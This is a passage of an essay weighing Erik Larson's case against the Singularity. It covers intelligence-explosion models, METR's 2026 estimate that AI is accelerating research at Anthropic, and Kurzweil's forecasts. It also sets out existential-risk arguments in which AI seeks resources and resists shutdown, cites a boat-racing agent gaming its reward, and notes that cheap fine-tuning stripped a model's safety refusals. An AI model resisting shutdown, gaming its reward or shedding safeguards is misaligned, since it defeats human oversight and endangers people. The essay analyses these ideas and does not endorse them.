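Chollet makes a better argument from the human record in his 2017 essay. He points out that civilisation, not any individual, will build a superhuman AI, using billions of brains and the books, mathematics and computers they have accumulated. By this argument, a single AI could not build a mind smarter than itself, just as no single person could. Larson similarly says that intelligence is social and situational, and that designing something smarter would draw in "the whole of culture and society".

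Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, he wrote, and this didn't stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed human civilisation's vast store of knowledge about Go after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that human brains don't combine very efficiently.

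Go and chess are the kind of task that Alice assigns to System X. A Go program can play millions of games, and the winner of each is clear immediately. A machine that generates a new idea for training AI has to test it, which may take weeks and many chips. Yudkowsky saw no sharp distinction between the two kinds of problem and asked his opponents to justify making one. Larson makes one without much justification, but Yudkowsky's examples don't rule out a difference. They do refute the general rule that a single system can't outdo what a civilisation has achieved.

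Chollet's argument is also weaker against an AI that runs as many copies. Thousands of machine researchers sharing their results would form a small civilisation, with humanity's books already in memory. The effort required for each new discovery would limit their progress.

### Thorstad and the cost of ideas

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the strongest academic case on Larson's side, though it hardly uses his arguments about minds. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human general intelligence. He disputes the claim that a long period of accelerating growth would then leave them orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like this needs extraordinary evidence, because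 fast growth often levels off. In a 1960 model, for example, the world's population became infinite by 2026.

Thorstad's most important reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but they needed huge increases in money and staff to do it because research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Machines that took over the research would still face the harder problems that remain.

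He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth stays at the same speed, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. New chip factories and power supplies take time to build, and transistors are already close to the size of atoms.

Thorstad adds that large increases in computing power produce much smaller increases in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in Elo ratings. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had already conceded that any measure on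 which intelligence explodes can be rescaled so that it doesn't.

Thorstad is more persuasive about Chalmers's central premise, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supports it by comparing Turing with an average person. The difference in their ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it isn't evidence about the hundredth round of improvement.

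But he argues against a very strong hypothesis. If AI research became ten times faster and then levelled off, there would be no singularity in his sense, but a decade of progress would still take only a year.

### A model of the feedback loop

Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided the research workforce grows fast enough. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. Even without more chips, better software gives these systems more research capacity, which they use to improve the software again.

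The outcome depends on a number, r. Each doubling of the total research effort so far yields r doublings of software quality, meaning how much AI research a fixed stock of chips can do. To double quality once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling costs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But after each doubling the AI researchers also work twice as fast. This gives:

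time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last doubling

Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. In theory, infinitely many doublings would finish in about 41 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes twelve months and growth is exponential. If r is 0.5, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four.

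Even when r is 2, each doubling takes 41 percent more effort than the last. In Thorstad's fishing analogy, each fisherman finds fewer fish per hour, but the number of fishermen is growing faster than the fish are running out. Diminishing returns stop the acceleration only when r is 1 or less.

Eth and Davidson conclude from the record of AI algorithms that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, meaning that r could be above 1 in this model. The evidence is thin. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models, and that targeted experiments are the best way forward.

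Computing power is the other big problem. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that training a system from scratch takes months and that testing new algorithms often takes a lot of computing. If chips are scarce, AI researchers who are twice as good won't get twice as much done. If they get only 1.41 times as much done and r is 2, this exactly cancels the acceleration, and every doubling takes as long as the last. Eth and Davidson think there are possible workarounds. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden guess that there is about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These guesses are far more modest than Bostrom's curve.

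### AI research in 2026

Larson asked in 2021 for "the barest, even remotely plausible blueprint". AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. To measure the effect, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

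The estimate is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the estimate.

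By these numbers, AI is speeding up human research but has not yet closed the loop. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then on the simplest reading the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. Three-fifths of current progress would then happen without AI, whereas almost none would in a closed loop.

But the feedback is real. At Anthropic, models that are good at well-defined work seem to be helping people build more capable models sooner, without anyone having to explain insight first. In Larson's story, better System X abilities got Alice no closer to a smarter machine.

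It is unclear whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns had yet appeared, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One doubling of the pace can't confirm that, because r depends on how successive doublings compare. As machines take over the well-defined work, progress will depend more on the work people still have to do, such as deciding which experiments to run. But METR's evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers.

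## What the critique means for Singularity forecasts and existential risk

METR's estimate covers a few months at one company, while Kurzweil thinks he sees acceleration throughout the history of technology and uses it to predict dates. Larson attacks this reasoning at the end of his third chapter and in his short fourth one. He argues that Kurzweil's law isn't a law, that nobody can test a forecast whose date can always be postponed, and that laboratory work kept falling short of what had been envisioned.

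### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns summarises a selection of inventions, whereas a law of physics states what must happen under given conditions and is refuted by a clear exception. The acceleration depends partly on which inventions are selected. Larson's illustration goes straight from the printing press to electronic computing and the internet, which arrived less than thirty years apart. The telegraph and the telephone surely belong on the list too, and they came less than forty years apart in the nineteenth century. If we include them, the gaps shrink very little over the next hundred years. People also remember recent inventions better than old ones, so somebody making such a list in 1900 would probably have found history speeding up towards their own time.

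Kurzweil has better evidence in the price of computing, which has fallen roughly exponentially for decades and can be measured without deciding what counts as a milestone. A trend like this can support a forecast, but according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil treats exponential progress as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. Larson's objection counts against that claim even if Kurzweil's predicted dates turn out to be right.

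### Dates that fell due

Kurzweil hasn't postponed his predictions. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as expecting machines to do "everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and he kept both that date and his 2045 date for the Singularity in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, with two-hour interviews instead of five-minute chats. These predictions are easy to falsify. The first is also strict, because a machine that could prove theorems but not repair a tap would not fulfill it.

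Larson's charge that believers keep postponing the date fits the tradition of such forecasts better than it fits Kurzweil. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, which is close to Kurzweil's prediction but with a deadline of 1985. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and the thirty years Vinge allowed ended in 2023. These forecasts failed, but the belief behind them persisted. According to the review in The New Atlantis, each generation has had its own prophets of human-level AI and its own skeptics.

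Nobody can falsify the belief that human-level AI is bound to arrive some day, because it sets no deadline, but it could still come true. The failed predictions of specific dates show that forecasters were overconfident about timing. They are only weak evidence that human-level AI will never arrive.

A forecasting record also depends on who scores it. The publisher of Kurzweil's 2024 book credits him with dozens of correct long-range predictions, but that count is hard to judge without knowing how many he made. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) is more useful because it scored eighteen months of AI forecasts by several groups. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and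 Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year. Models reached 94 percent by September.

These forecasts covered only months, and revenue and test scores are weak evidence about whether a Singularity will happen in 2045. But the laboratories exceeded expectations over this period, which is the opposite of the pattern Larson described in 2021. Todd's finding that company leaders were slightly too optimistic does support Larson's suspicion of hype, since those leaders had the most to gain from optimism. Honigmann, reviewing Kurzweil's book in The Spectator, remarks that Kurzweil was once thought wildly over-optimistic but now looks conservative beside much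 of Silicon Valley.

### Testing Larson's own claims

Larson chose the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles by Chollet, to test his own claims about progress. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In Mind Matters' *Machine Intelligence and Reasoning* (November 2024), Larson argued that poor scores on ARC showed we were not on a path to human-level AI. The best score he cited was 34 percent, which he called worse than flipping a coin. That comparison is wrong, because the solver must produce a whole grid. A three-by-three grid with ten colours can be filled in a billion ways, so guessing would score almost nothing.

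A month later OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 percent on that version of ARC, and 88 percent with far more computing power. Chollet then released a harder version. In *Part 2* (2025), the second half of his Mind Matters essay on generalizable AI, Larson wrote that the best systems essentially failed it and that progress toward real generalization was "nil". He was right about the scores. In May 2025 o3 managed only 3 percent. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent on that version. Frontier models scored under 1 percent on a third version when it launched in March 2026. Astra scored 70.3 percent on it with the standard test setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes these results from ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

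Larson could answer, following Chollet, that a system may handle new examples only because its developers anticipated the problem and prepared it. The adapted setup is preparation of this kind, so the 100 percent score is weaker evidence than the 70.3 percent. Developers also knew that ARC existed and could train their models on similar puzzles. But Larson relied on ARC because he thought it limited the advantage from preparation, and 70.3 percent on the standard setup is far above zero.

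Larson can still appeal to other tests, such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which he mentions in the same essay. It requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee, and solving puzzles on a screen can't show that a robot could do this. Still, the ARC results count heavily against his argument in 2024 and 2025, when he used ARC as evidence that the field was making no progress.

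Many others shared Larson's doubts. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that surveyed 475 experts. Of those who answered, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level general AI. Their answers concerned only scaling, so they could be right even if a laboratory reaches human-level general AI by adding something new.

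### The case for existential risk, step by step

The classic argument that AI threatens humanity's existence has roughly five steps:

1. Somebody will build a superintelligence.
2. Its intelligence will not by itself give it goals that are good for us.
3. Its makers will fail to give it the goals they intended.
4. Whatever its goals are, it will have reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down.
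5. People will be unable to stop it.

Larson's opening chapters are almost entirely about the first step, the arrival of superintelligence, and contain little about goals or control. He denies that superintelligence is inevitable, but the argument for existential risk needs only a serious chance of it. Someone who is certain that superintelligence is coming, and who thinks there is a one in five chance that the remaining steps all hold, should put the risk at 20 percent. If Larson persuades them that the chance of superintelligence is only one in four, the risk falls to 5 percent. A 5 percent chance of extinction would still be an emergency. To dismiss the danger this way, Larson would have to show that superintelligence is close to impossible, which he declined to do in 2021.

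He has since also attacked the steps about goals. In a podcast interview excerpted in Mind Matters' *The Singularity — When We Merge With AI — Won’t Happen* (2024), he called worrying about existential risk "wasted energy". He thinks people who worry about it assume that a smart enough machine comes alive. He pointed out that a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but has no feelings about how we treat it. He would "bet the farm" that machines won't acquire motivations that could be misaligned with ours.

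This misses Bostrom's premises, neither of which requires a machine to be alive or to feel anything. A chess program protects its queen because losing the queen usually means losing the game. A system can also pursue the wrong goal without having feelings. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program they had trained on a boat-racing game, using the game's score as its reward. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored higher on average than human players without ever finishing the race.

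Larson makes a better version of the objection in his August 2025 review of Robert Skidelsky's book *Mindless* for the Los Angeles Review of Books. In passages reproduced in Mind Matters' *Erik J. Larson Reviews Sobering Recent Book on AI Shaping Society* (2025), he argues that even technical talk of alignment and superintelligence anthropomorphizes machines, and that theorists "smuggle in a theory of mind" while claiming to discuss only optimization. The objection has some merit. The paper-clip story assumes a machine that holds one goal for years and directs everything it does toward it, but training may instead produce a set of habits that don't amount to any such goal. This would weaken the third and fourth steps. Researchers can investigate whether trained systems behave this way, but Larson says only that there is no evidence of machines "coming alive", which doesn't answer the question.

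### Danger without an explosion

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training rather than craft them, so nobody chooses the goals the systems end up with. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, calls the results "alien drives". Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy sweets and use contraception. Similarly, a system trained to please its users might develop drives that merely coincided with pleasing them during training.

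None of this requires a single scale of intelligence, and it doesn't matter whether the capable system comes from an intelligence explosion or from twenty years of ordinary engineering. It does require a system that can defeat humanity, so Larson can still question the first step. His demand for a mechanism is also a reason to doubt the confident claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But that claim is conditional, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building such a system, so they reject inevitability as firmly as Larson does.

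Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power artificial superintelligence would give to whoever or whatever wields it, rather than a machine rebellion. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but if one exists, machines that greatly speed up science could find it sooner and put it within reach of people who lack the skill to find it themselves. His example is a doomsday cult that asks for help with an engineered virus. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that worked on chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s, had scientifically trained followers and killed dozens of people, but its attacks had limited success.

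Nielsen thinks companies will provide only unstable protection by training their systems to refuse dangerous requests, because other groups will build systems without this safeguard or remove it. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an open model far more helpful with dangerous biology. Nielsen takes more seriously the argument that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, but he thinks this works only if the dangers arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

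Larson has already accepted much of this. In the interview where he dismissed existential risk, he warned that "very bad actors" would use very powerful machines to ruin the markets or bring down the power grid. Nielsen complains that people who find rogue machines implausible wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk, and Larson draws that conclusion. Nielsen assumes for the sake of argument that somebody has built a superintelligence, but a recipe for ruin would need outstanding ability in only a few sciences. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and such a system could fail Wozniak's coffee test and still be dangerous in a biology laboratory.

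*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower route to existential catastrophe that requires no malicious actor. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one by one, that need weakens, and so does people's ability to push back when institutions stop serving them. Each replacement may make sense to whoever carries it out, but the combined effect may be impossible to reverse. A lasting gap in what machines can do would help, because institutions would still need people to fill it. Larson's arguments about abduction therefore matter to this scenario, but only if the gap is wide enough to give many people bargaining power.

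Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the existential risk for reasons that don't depend on any such gap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They focus on how much power people give a system rather than how intelligent it is. They argue that a machine that misread instructions as badly as the paper-clip maximiser does would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. This argument is more robust than Larson's because high scores on ARC don't weaken it.

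It does depend on people being careful about what they hand over to machines, and they haven't always been. Nielsen points to Dead Hand, a Soviet system that was designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were killed, even though nobody thought it was intelligent.

### The cost of the myth, and Larson's second book

Larson thinks the myth does harm even if superintelligence never arrives. According to Cox (2024), who reviewed Larson's book for an information-science journal, Larson believes the myth draws investment into a doomed project and away from the study of human intelligence. In the 2024 interview, Larson called the previous decade one of the least innovative in a long time and described AI research as "tweaks to neural networks". That view was hard to defend even then, and mathematical results from 2026 have made it harder. Cox objects that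 Larson treats general AI as the right goal without asking whether its social dangers make it undesirable.

Larson's worry about how people respond to AI has held up better. In the Wall Street Journal, David Shaywitz singled out his concern with "learned passivity", the habit of assuming that AI will solve our problems and neglecting our own ingenuity. This concern doesn't depend on AI being weak, because better machines make it more tempting to leave the thinking to them. Larson's essays have moved in this direction. In a summary on his Mind Matters page, he writes that we seem to be moving toward "some sort of centralized loss of agency". This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, though Larson treats it as a cultural problem.

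Larson has become more skeptical of machine minds since 2021. In August 2023 he started a newsletter, Colligo, and in an early post excerpted in Mind Matters' *Mythic AI is Dangerous* (2023) he still called human-level AI an open question. He found ChatGPT "certainly impressive" but confined to the web and unable to drive a car. By the 2024 interview he was urging people to drop the premise that we are machines. In May 2025 he asked whether the open-ended generalization that people manage is "even possible in a machine". The Independent Institute's reviewer, who heard him speak at a conference, had already thought he seemed more convinced that trying to build a mind is futile than his book suggested. He has widened his definition of intelligence to include learning, but he hasn't softened his view of the risk.

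In October 2025 Larson published another piece in the Los Angeles Review of Books, *The Return of the Luddites*, which reviews Bender and Hanna's attack on AI hype, *The AI Con*. In September 2026 he founded the Larson Institute for Intelligence and Agency, a forum for research on artificial intelligence, human intelligence and the future of agency.

Larson wrote his second nonfiction book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, with the investor Chee-We Ng for MIT Press. An earlier announcement gave a release date of October 27, 2026, but Massive Bookshop lists it as out of stock and dates it May 11, 2027, so it had probably not appeared by early December. According to the publisher's description, Larson and Ng argue that developers should stop aiming for autonomous superintelligent agents and build systems that support human judgment. They still describe today's models as statistical induction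 without any grasp of meaning or consequence.

Larson advises against pursuing autonomous superintelligence because he thinks the pursuit wastes talent and belittles human thought. People who instead fear that it will succeed have a more urgent reason to accept the same advice.
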